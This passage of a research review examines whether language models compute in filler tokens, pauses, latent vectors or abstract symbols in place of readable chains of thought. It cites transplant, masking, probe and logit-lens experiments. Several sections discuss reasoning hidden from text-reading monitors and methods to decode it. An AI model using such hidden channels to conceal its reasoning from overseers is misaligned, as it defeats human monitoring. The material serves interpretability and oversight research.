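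The researchers also tested whether particular dots mattered. In the two-fact task with 50 dots, they had used the lens to find the first atomic number at 12 of the 53 filler positions. Transplanting only those 12 moved the donor's answer up by 65 places, compared with 70 for all 53. Transplanting the other 41 moved it up by 12 places and never made the model give the donor's answer.

These transplants are the best evidence that a large model does question-specific work at filler positions. A general cue, such as "answer carefully", would be the same for tungsten and silicon, so it couldn't make 136 in particular more likely.

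It is less clear how much of the gain in accuracy depends on the computation at the filler positions. The model rarely switched to the donor's answer, perhaps because it could still use the original question at the answer position and do part of the calculation there. On the equations, the transplant changed the model's answer 35% of the time, but usually to one wrong for both questions. On two-fact addition, DeepSeek V3 stored both facts in the filler and relied on them, yet its accuracy rose by only three points. It may often have been able to do the same work without the dots.

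### Filler compared with written reasoning

The equations allow a more direct comparison with a chain of thought. In the example from the table, the values follow in order:

51 → 102 → 81 → 243 → 164

The model doubles 51 and subtracts 21, then triples 81 and subtracts 79. Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to map where such values appeared in DeepSeek V3, averaging over 500 questions in each of three conditions.

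When the model answered immediately, the values appeared at the answer position, with the early ones in lower layers and the answer near the top. With 25 dots, the values appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers, but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it.

So the dots look more like the model's ordinary single pass, spread over more positions, than like a silent chain of thought. We would expect this in a standard transformer. The researchers caution that the comparison is visual, aggregated, and limited to one task, and they don't claim to have shown that the model uses two different algorithms.

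Four steps should fit easily within 60 layers without any dots, so it isn't clear why the dots help so much. Each prompt defines five variables with nonsense names, and the model has to find the ones it needs. Extra positions could let it look up several definitions at once, or do each step more reliably. The published experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities.

### What makes one filler better than another in Qwen3-235B

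In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani and colleagues asked Qwen3-235B to count the variables in short pieces of code. Filler made of animal names helped the model a lot, while filler made of Fibonacci numbers helped only a little. Both fillers were 100 tokens long, so the number of extra positions can't explain the difference.

The researchers investigated the difference with activation patching, which copies vectors from one run of a model into another. They ran the model with Fibonacci filler but, at a single layer, replaced the vectors at all filler positions with those from a run with animal names. They measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two fillers this closed.

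| Layer patched | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of gap closed | 95% | 93% | 111% | 114% | 79% | 54% | 40% | −13% | −7% | −6% |

Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the benefit arises in early layers, but the layer 0 result is weak evidence for this. A layer 0 vector contains little except its token's identity, so replacing it is almost the same as replacing the Fibonacci numbers with animal names in the prompt. We would expect that to close the gap whatever the mechanism.

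Patching helps less after layer 30, and by layer 70 it no longer helps, presumably because the answer position has already read what it needs from the filler. If so, most of the reading happens between about layers 30 and 70 of the model's 94. The experiment doesn't show what the answer position reads. The researchers point out that the early vectors may steer later computation without containing any useful results.

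The order of the filler mattered too. Fifty tokens of animal names followed by 50 of Fibonacci numbers worked nearly as well as animal names alone. The reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone, even though half the tokens were the more helpful animal names. A cue effect, in which the first few tokens influence how the model treats everything after them, fits this result better than extra room for computation does. Since later filler positions can attend to earlier ones, the result could also mean that computation builds up along the filler and that unhelpful early tokens disrupt it.

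The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the correct answer from the average of the filler vectors. At layer 75, the probe was right 70% of the time with animal names and 55% with Fibonacci numbers. A probe on the model without filler got 56%, and guessing would get 20%. Animal names therefore seem to leave more information about the answer in the filler. The probe doesn't show whether the model uses this information, and nobody has reported transplants on Qwen like those on DeepSeek V3.

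### A gain when the filler cannot see the question

To test whether filler has to read the question, Baherwani and colleagues used an attention mask, which prevents chosen positions from attending to others. They prevented the filler from attending to anything before it, while the answer position could still attend to the filler. Under this mask, the filler positions compute the same thing for every question. These are the results for four-digit multiplication:

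| Qwen3-235B, % correct | No filler | Filler | Filler that can't see the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, no solved examples | 57.3 | 60.9 | 60.7 |
| Counting, no solved examples, separate runs | 41.8 | 47.2 | 48.8 |
| Random numbers, ten solved examples | 64.3 | 66.4 | 68.4 |

The gain remained in all three cases. The scores are noisy, ranging from 47.2% to 50.8% across four sets of runs with counting and no mask. The first two rows also start from very different baselines, although they use the same task and filler. But if the gain depended mainly on what the mask blocks, the mask should have removed most of the second row's gain of five points or more, and it removed none.

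Parallel computation on the question can't explain these gains, because the mask stops filler positions from attending to the question. This is also true of the third filler, despite its scrambled order. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler may redistribute attention, or that moving the answer further from the question may have an effect. The filler may also act as a cue.

The masking results cover only multiplication. On variable counting, where all 17 kinds of filler helped, Qwen could still be using the filler as scratch space. Testing the mask on DeepSeek V3 with the equations would also be useful. If that model uses filler positions to work on the question, preventing those positions from attending to the question should eliminate most of the 30-point gain.

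### Meaningless tokens before the question

Filler can help even when it comes before the question and so cannot attend to it. In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues put a row of slashes between the system prompt and the question, then had models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters solve maths problems. Scores rose by 0.3 to 2.6 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and by 0.2 to 5.2 points on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, so the largest gain there is less than two problems.

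Their explanation starts with attention in the first layer. Suppose that the slashes take a tenth of the attention that a word in the question would otherwise give to real text. The slashes all have nearly the same value vector, *v*, so the head's output becomes

new output = 0.9 × old output + 0.1 × *v*.

The old output shrinks slightly and shifts in a fixed direction. Fewer neurons in the first layer's MLP then have activations near zero. Shi and colleagues think this helps because digits, operators and conjunctions, which matter a lot for reasoning, have an unusually large share of activations near zero.

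Researchers tested the idea by removing the slashes and pushing some of the near-zero activations outward by random amounts. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised the MATH-500 score from 72.4% to 73.4%, while the slashes raised it to 75.0%. For Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the score from 43.0% to 45.8%, while the slashes raised it to 44.9%. So changing the activations can improve scores without any extra positions.

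The gains from the tokens themselves depend on which token is used and where it is placed. Shi and colleagues compared slashes with question marks using the best-performing length for each, which tends to exaggerate the benefit, but question marks still lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score to 69.6%. Slashes at the start of the prompt lowered it to the same score, and slashes at the end lowered it to zero because the model kept writing slashes.

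This mechanism can't explain what Brauer and colleagues found. It works by changing the vectors of the question's words, and those words can attend to filler only if the filler comes first. Dots after the question leave those vectors unchanged. The dots could still shift the activations at the answer position, which might account for some of Qwen3-235B's gain under the mask. But that shift would be the same for every question, so it couldn't carry information about tungsten from one question to another.

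### Decoding the hidden values without knowing them

When Brauer and colleagues mapped the atomic numbers, they already knew which numbers to look for. Someone checking a model's reasoning usually wouldn't. They therefore also developed a procedure that starts from the hidden vectors alone:

1. Apply the logit lens at every filler position, in the upper half of the network.
2. Subtract each token's average probability over all the questions, to remove tokens that score highly everywhere.
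3. Add up the remaining scores over positions and layers, and keep the 50 highest tokens.
4. Show this list to a Claude model, without the question or the answer, and ask which numbers or concepts it points to.

One list for two-fact addition began with the Chinese character for boron, followed by "Neptune", "filler" and "93", with "uranium" a little further down. These entries suggest the elements boron and neptunium, whose atomic numbers are 5 and 93.

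The table shows how often the procedure recovered the hidden values in questions that the model answered correctly. For two-fact addition, it had to recover both numbers.

| Task and model | Among the top two tokens | Among Claude Sonnet 4.6's top two guesses |
|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition, DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 94.3% |
| Two-fact addition, DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 82.3% |
| Two-fact addition, Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 90.0% |
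| Letter position, DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter position, Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 90.2% |
| Equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% |

When the researchers gave Sonnet the list from a different question, its success rate fell to about 1%, so it wasn't simply guessing likely values. They also tested which parts of the lists Sonnet used for two-fact addition. When they left only the numbers in DeepSeek V3's lists, Sonnet's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 36.4%. When they kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, it fell to 39.2%.

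Brauer and colleagues conclude that Sonnet chooses among numbers already in the list, using the words as context. That is probably right for most questions, but in the 39% where those numbers were gone, Sonnet presumably worked them out from the names of the elements. The names still came from the model's hidden vectors, but how much Sonnet can help in this way depends on the subject. It added almost nothing on the equations, which offer no such context.

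For tasks like these, someone who can read the model's vectors can recover reasoning that a row of dots hides from someone reading only the text. The evidence covers hidden values with a short name, such as a number, an element or a city, in models that weren't trained to conceal them. The logit lens can miss anything that doesn't correspond to a token, so a plan or an intention might be much harder to recover. Computation might also be much harder to recover from a model trained to keep it unreadable. The method requires the full hidden vectors, so outsiders can't use it to check what Claude, Gemini or GPT models do with their filler tokens.

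## Chains of thought with the words corrupted, removed or replaced by vectors

Replacing a chain of thought with dots removes both its written results and the feedback of each step's output into the model, but other experiments change one and keep the other. In the cleanest comparison, on grade-school maths, a small model that fed hidden vectors back to its first layer got about two thirds of the gain that a written chain of thought gave. The same model with pause tokens got less than a third of that gain.

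| Change to the chain of thought | Useful content | Feedback | Added positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots replace it | No | No | Yes |
| Steps from an unrelated problem replace it | No | Tokens return, but carry nothing about the problem | Yes |
| Hidden vectors replace it | Yes, but not in words | Yes | Yes |
| Learned symbols replace it | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| Training gradually removes it | No | No | No |

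### Wrong steps in the examples

*Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) uses prompts whose solved examples were rewritten so that the reasoning made no sense. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid solution is 32 + 42 = 74, then 74 − 35 = 39. In the invalid one, the sister has 42 − 32 = 10 more chocolates than Leah, then 10 + 35 = 45 and 45 − 6 = 39, although there is no 6 in the problem.

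The experiments tested a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on 800 GSM8K problems and on Bamboogle, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The Bamboogle score measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one.

| Examples in the prompt | GSM8K | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4 | 20.6 |
| Valid reasoning | 48.5 | 45.2 |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5 | 39.4 |
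| Valid reasoning, shuffled | 23.1 | 33.8 |
| Reasoning about something else | 11.0 | 23.9 |

On GSM8K, accuracy was 15.4% without chain-of-thought prompting, 48.5% with valid examples and 39.5% with invalid ones, so the invalid examples preserved 73% of the gain. The drop from valid to invalid examples is probably not due to chance, because the two prompts led to different outcomes on 196 problems, and only the valid examples led to the correct answer on 134 of them.

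Only the examples were invalid, so the result doesn't show that the content of a chain of thought hardly matters. The model wrote its own reasoning for each new problem, and when its answer was right, that reasoning was almost always sound. The examples therefore mainly prompt the model to write relevant steps in order, which it had already learned to do in pretraining. We can't tell from this experiment whether the model then used those steps.

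The last row is more informative about that. In its prompt, the example question about chocolates came with a solution about the length of Patricia's hair, using different numbers. Wang and colleagues read 20 of the chains the model wrote under this prompt, and 15 had drifted to other subjects. These chains still gave the model extra positions and fed its own tokens back to it, yet it did worse than with no reasoning. However, the example solutions also ended in wrong answers (21 chocolates instead of 39), which could have taught the model to ignore the question.

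### Models trained on the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) corrupted the reasoning the model itself writes. They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Most of their models wrote a trace of A*, a standard pathfinding algorithm, before giving the path. The trace lists each cell the algorithm considers, with the distance travelled so far and an estimate of the distance left.

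For one model, the researchers shuffled the traces among the 500,000 training mazes, so that each maze was paired with a search through a different maze. The table shows the percentage of mazes each model solved. All three models were trained on the same kind of maze, and the last three columns give their results on other kinds.

| Training | Same kind | Kruskal | Depth-first | Cave-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
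| Path only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Correct trace, then path | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| Shuffled trace, then path | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 |

The model trained on shuffled traces never wrote a valid search of the maze it was given, but it solved about as many mazes as the model trained on correct traces. When the researchers trained models on another kind of maze, the one trained on shuffled traces solved 89.1% of mazes, compared with 56.2% for the one trained on correct traces. A second training run gave a similar result.

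So the gain can't come from correct written steps. It can't come from informative feedback either, because the shuffled traces contain nothing about the current maze. The most obvious remaining explanation is parallel width, since the trace often adds thousands of positions after the maze.

Alternatively, the traces may help during training. They contain many facts about grids, such as which cells are neighbours, and a model trained only on paths sees far fewer tokens from which to learn these facts. To help distinguish the two explanations, one could have the model answer without its trace, or train another model with the same number of dots in place of each trace.

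The task also differs from most tests of filler because the answer is a path that the model writes step by step, with feedback after each step. So even if its trace is useless, the model can do sequential work while it answers, which it couldn't do if the answer were a single number.

To see whether the result extends to ordinary language models, Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained model Qwen3-8B on 50,000 mazes.

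| Qwen3-8B, % solved | Same kind | Depth-first | Cave-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.3 | 1.3 | 14.5 |
| Path only | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| Correct trace, then path | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Shuffled trace, then path | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

The researchers see preliminary support for their earlier findings here, since the model trained on shuffled traces did far better than the model without fine-tuning. But the model trained only on paths is a fairer comparison. Compared with that model, the one trained on shuffled traces did no better on these three kinds of maze and scored 23 points lower on the cave-like ones, while the one trained on correct traces scored 21 points higher on the depth-first mazes. The researchers note that Qwen may have seen maze problems before, which would explain why so little help was enough.

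The large benefit from irrelevant tokens did not carry over to a pretrained model, even on the same task. There is even less reason to expect it in a model that is only prompted, because that model has not been trained on irrelevant traces.

The maze experiments do show that a correct answer can follow invalid steps. On mazes harder than those in its training data, a model trained on correct traces wrote a valid trace for only 52% of the mazes it solved. But one wrong entry among thousands of tokens makes a trace invalid, so many of the invalid traces may have been mostly right.

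### Changing one number in the chain

If a model uses its written results, changing one of them should change the answer in a predictable way. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, tested this on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on long multiplication and on finding the route through a grid of numbers with the largest total. The test works like this:

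1. The model writes out its working for a problem such as 8493 × 8877.
2. Software changes one number. In the step 8493 × 7, for example, it changes the first carry from 2 to 4.
3. The software deletes everything after that number, and the model continues from there.
4. The researchers compare the model's answer with the one that follows from the changed number.

In this example, the model then wrote 8493 × 7 = 59471, as a carry of 4 implies, instead of the correct 59451. On multiplication, the final answer matched the prediction in 7,383 of 9,999 cases, or 74%. The match rate was higher on the grid problems.

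In about half of the failures, the model took a shortcut. For example, in 7967 × 1000, it copied 7967 and ignored the altered carry, because multiplying by 1 doesn't require the carries. In some of the successes, the software had changed the final result at the end of the working, so the model only had to copy it.

This experiment isolates the effect of the tokens' content. The edit doesn't change the number of tokens before it, and the model can still read the original question, yet it usually continues from the false value. Lanham and colleagues had made similar edits to whole sentences, but here the researchers could calculate which answer should follow from the false value. The main limitation is that the model had trained on about 90,000 examples of this kind of working. An ordinary model explaining its answer to a history question may rely much less on its written steps.

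The intermediate values don't have to be readable. When Zhu and colleagues removed words such as "carry" and "digit", the model did about as well as before. They also replaced the digits of each intermediate result with a single vector that encoded them. This made almost no difference on multiplication, but accuracy fell by 9% on one size of grid.

They then merged pairs of neighbouring results in the grid problems, so that each step could take the model three rounds of comparing and adding instead of one. The model could still do this when the results were small, but its accuracy fell almost to zero when they were larger. This fits the idea that a chain of thought adds serial depth by dividing a calculation into pieces small enough for a single pass.

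### Answers that are ready before the reasoning ends

Large models also write reasoning for questions they could have answered immediately. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied how early the final answer becomes available in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, two open models that their developers trained to reason at length. The questions were multiple-choice, with four options. At many points in each chain of thought, the researchers tried to predict the model's final answer by three methods:

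- A probe read the model's hidden vectors up to that point.
- Forced answering cut the reasoning off and made the model choose an option.
- A monitor, in this case Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and reported whether it pointed to an answer.

On MMLU, whose questions mostly test recall, the probe and forced answering were accurate near the start, but the monitor needed much more of the text. For 215 of 522 questions, the probe on DeepSeek-R1 began with at least 90% confidence in one option and never dropped below that. One of these questions asked what "New World Order" meant. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same.

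On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods instead started near chance accuracy and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the probe's rate of improvement and the monitor's. A difference near zero means the text revealed the answer about as fast as the hidden vectors did.

| Probe compared with monitor | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
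| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The contrast is much weaker for GPT-OSS, so the text can lag behind the model's internal answer even on hard questions. Difficulty also depends on the model. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the probe's accuracy began near chance even on MMLU and improved mostly in the second half of the reasoning.

These measurements don't isolate any of the four explanations, but they can show when the answer is already available at the first step. In those cases the remaining tokens can't add much, whether through content, feedback or width. On GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek-R1's text and its internal answer developed together, which somewhat favours content and feedback. If the model were solving the problems through hidden parallel work, we might expect the probe to detect the answer before the text reached it.

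An early answer can still change. On a question about Python 3, DeepSeek-R1 first favoured the answer for Python 2, then identified the difference at step 38 and corrected its answer. Even so, much of the text seems unnecessary. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original performance. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence saved half the tokens, with the same relative drop in performance.

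### Feeding a vector back instead of a word

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), which works as follows:

1. The model reads the question and a marker that begins the hidden reasoning.
2. At the marker, it runs all its layers and produces a final vector h₁, which it doesn't convert into a word.
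3. It uses h₁ as the input to the first layer at the next position, where it runs all its layers again and produces h₂.
4. It repeats this a fixed number of times (six for the maths problems).
5. A second marker ends the hidden reasoning, and the model writes its answer in words.

The model learns this in stages. It first trains on full written solutions. Later stages replace the first reasoning step with two vectors, then the first two steps with four, and so on until no written steps are left. The model is trained only to predict the text that follows the vectors, with no target for the vectors themselves. The error signal can flow back through all the vectors because no sampling interrupts it.

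The experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. ProsQA is a set of logic puzzles in which the model must follow a chain of statements such as "every yumpus is a rempus" while avoiding many dead ends.

| GPT-2, % correct | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Pauses, without staged training | 16.4 | 75.9 |
| Vectors, without staged training | 14.4 | 76.1 |
| Staged training, nothing added | 21.6 | 95.5 |
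| Staged training with pauses | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Staged training with vectors | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Written chain of thought | 42.9 | 77.5 |

On GSM8K, writing out a chain of thought scores 26.4 points higher than answering immediately. The table's rows split this gain into four steps. Staged training alone adds 5.1 points, six pauses add another 2.5, and feeding vectors back instead of using pauses adds 10.0. Using the written chain instead of the vectors adds the remaining 8.8.

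The ten-point difference between pauses and vectors comes close to isolating the effect of feedback from that of parallel width. Pauses and vectors occupy the same positions, and both models trained on the same schedule, but only the vectors carry results from the last layer back to the first. When Hao and colleagues converted the first vector into word scores, the top tokens often corresponded to intermediate results of the calculation, so the vectors seem to do much of what written steps do.

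The last 8.8 points may not come from the words either. The written solutions averaged 25 tokens, compared with six vectors, and accuracy rose as the number of vectors per reasoning step increased from zero to one to two. Written solutions also provide a correct target for every step, which the vectors lack. *SIM-CoT* (2025) adds a training signal for each hidden step and reports more stable training.

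On ProsQA, nearly all of the improvement came from the training schedule, since staged training without any vectors scored 95.5%, against 97.0% with them. Hao and colleagues found that a vector can represent several possible next steps at once, and they argue that this lets the model explore many paths before it commits to one. In one puzzle, the concept with the highest score after the first vector was not on the path that the model favoured after the second. This may well describe what the vectors contain, but it isn't needed to explain the model's score.

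### Symbols without a human meaning

Coconut changes how the model runs, and its vectors can't go through ordinary sampling. *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) keeps ordinary sampling but replaces the words with new tokens. Its method, Abstract Chain-of-Thought, adds these tokens to an existing model's vocabulary, each starting from a random vector. In the paper's example, a question about a car journey, the model writes 13 symbols beginning "C AE F A BB D" instead of an eight-step solution in words, then answers "120 km".

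Because the model can't use meaningless tokens at first, training proceeds in steps:

1. The researchers line up a question, a written solution, a row of random symbols and the answer. The symbols' positions can attend to the written solution, but the answer's positions can't. Whatever the answer needs from the solution has to pass through the symbols' positions.
2. The written solution is gone in the next step. The model produces symbols from the question alone and trains on the correct answer.
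3. The researchers repeat these two steps, with the model now choosing the symbols in both of them.
4. Reinforcement learning then favours rows of symbols that lead to good responses.

Ramji and colleagues report performance comparable to written reasoning with up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens. They tested competition maths (MATH-500), instruction following (AlpacaEval) and questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA). At best, 86 symbols replace about 1,000 written tokens.

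This is good evidence that models don't need readable words to benefit from a chain of thought, but it doesn't show whether the benefit comes from feedback or from width. If the set had 64 symbols, each could carry at most 6 bits back to the first layer, so 13 of them could carry at most 78, about as much as five ordinary tokens. But the model can store far more information in the hidden vectors at those positions and read it through attention, as it could with pauses. The first training step encourages this because it routes the written solution through those vectors.

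The model uses a few symbols very often and most of them rarely, as people do with words. This suggests that the symbols aren't interchangeable, but it doesn't prove that the answer depends on which ones the model picks. A direct test would replace the sampled symbols with a fixed sequence. If accuracy barely changed, the symbols would be little more than filler that the model had been trained to use.

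### Removing the steps during training

The improvement from staged training alone raises the question of how much a model can do with no added tokens at all. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, studied this before Coconut, whose schedule builds on theirs. In one example, the model learns to multiply 12 by 34, with all digits in reverse order:

| Stage | What the model trains on |
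|---|---|
| First | 2 1 × 4 3 = 8 4 + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| Last | 2 1 × 4 3 = 8 0 4 |

The "8 4" and "0 6 3" are the partial results 48 and 360. The researchers remove the working a little at a time, starting from the left, and keep training the model on what remains. By the last stage, the model answers immediately.

In the comparison by Hao and colleagues, GPT-2 scores 30.0% on GSM8K with this method, 16.5% with ordinary training on answers, and 42.9% with a written chain of thought. The method therefore achieves about half of the gain from a written chain of thought, without adding anything when the model answers. None of the four explanations can account for this improvement, because the prompt has no extra text and the model has no extra positions. It must come from what the model learned in training.

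Deng and colleagues therefore distinguish two roles of written steps, which help the model learn the task and serve as a scratchpad when it answers. Comparing a model trained on full solutions with one trained only on answers measures both roles together, so it overstates the benefit of the scratchpad. Prompting experiments such as Wei's don't have this problem, because the same trained model answers with and without a chain of thought.

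Nye and colleagues, by contrast, found that earlier scratchpad training did not significantly help a model that later learned to answer directly. The gradual removal is a likely reason for the difference. If all the steps disappear at once, the model has to learn to do the whole calculation internally, whereas removing one token at a time lets it learn this in small parts.

Theorists have now proved that this can work for parity. In this version of the problem, the model sees n bits and has to learn to tell whether an odd number of 1s appear among k of them, without being told which k. As with 3SUM, learning from answers alone is very hard because partial progress doesn't improve accuracy. A model that has found seven of the eight relevant bits is still right only half the time on random inputs.

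*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer with log₂ k layers can learn the task in log₂ k training stages and then answer without writing the steps. The number of examples it needs grows only polynomially with n, as with a written chain of thought, instead of exponentially. With eight relevant bits, the result uses three layers and three stages, matching the three rounds it takes to combine eight bits in pairs. In the experiments, the calculation moved into deeper layers as training went on. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified transformer with a single layer. The model first learns to write the running parity, and then those steps are removed, starting from the left.

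Parity has a short parallel solution, so these proofs don't show that a model can be trained to do every chain of thought within its layers. If a calculation has more dependent steps than the layers can perform, and no parallel shortcut, the model would still need to feed its outputs back in as inputs. Many GSM8K problems take only a few steps, so training may limit immediate answers there as much as depth does.
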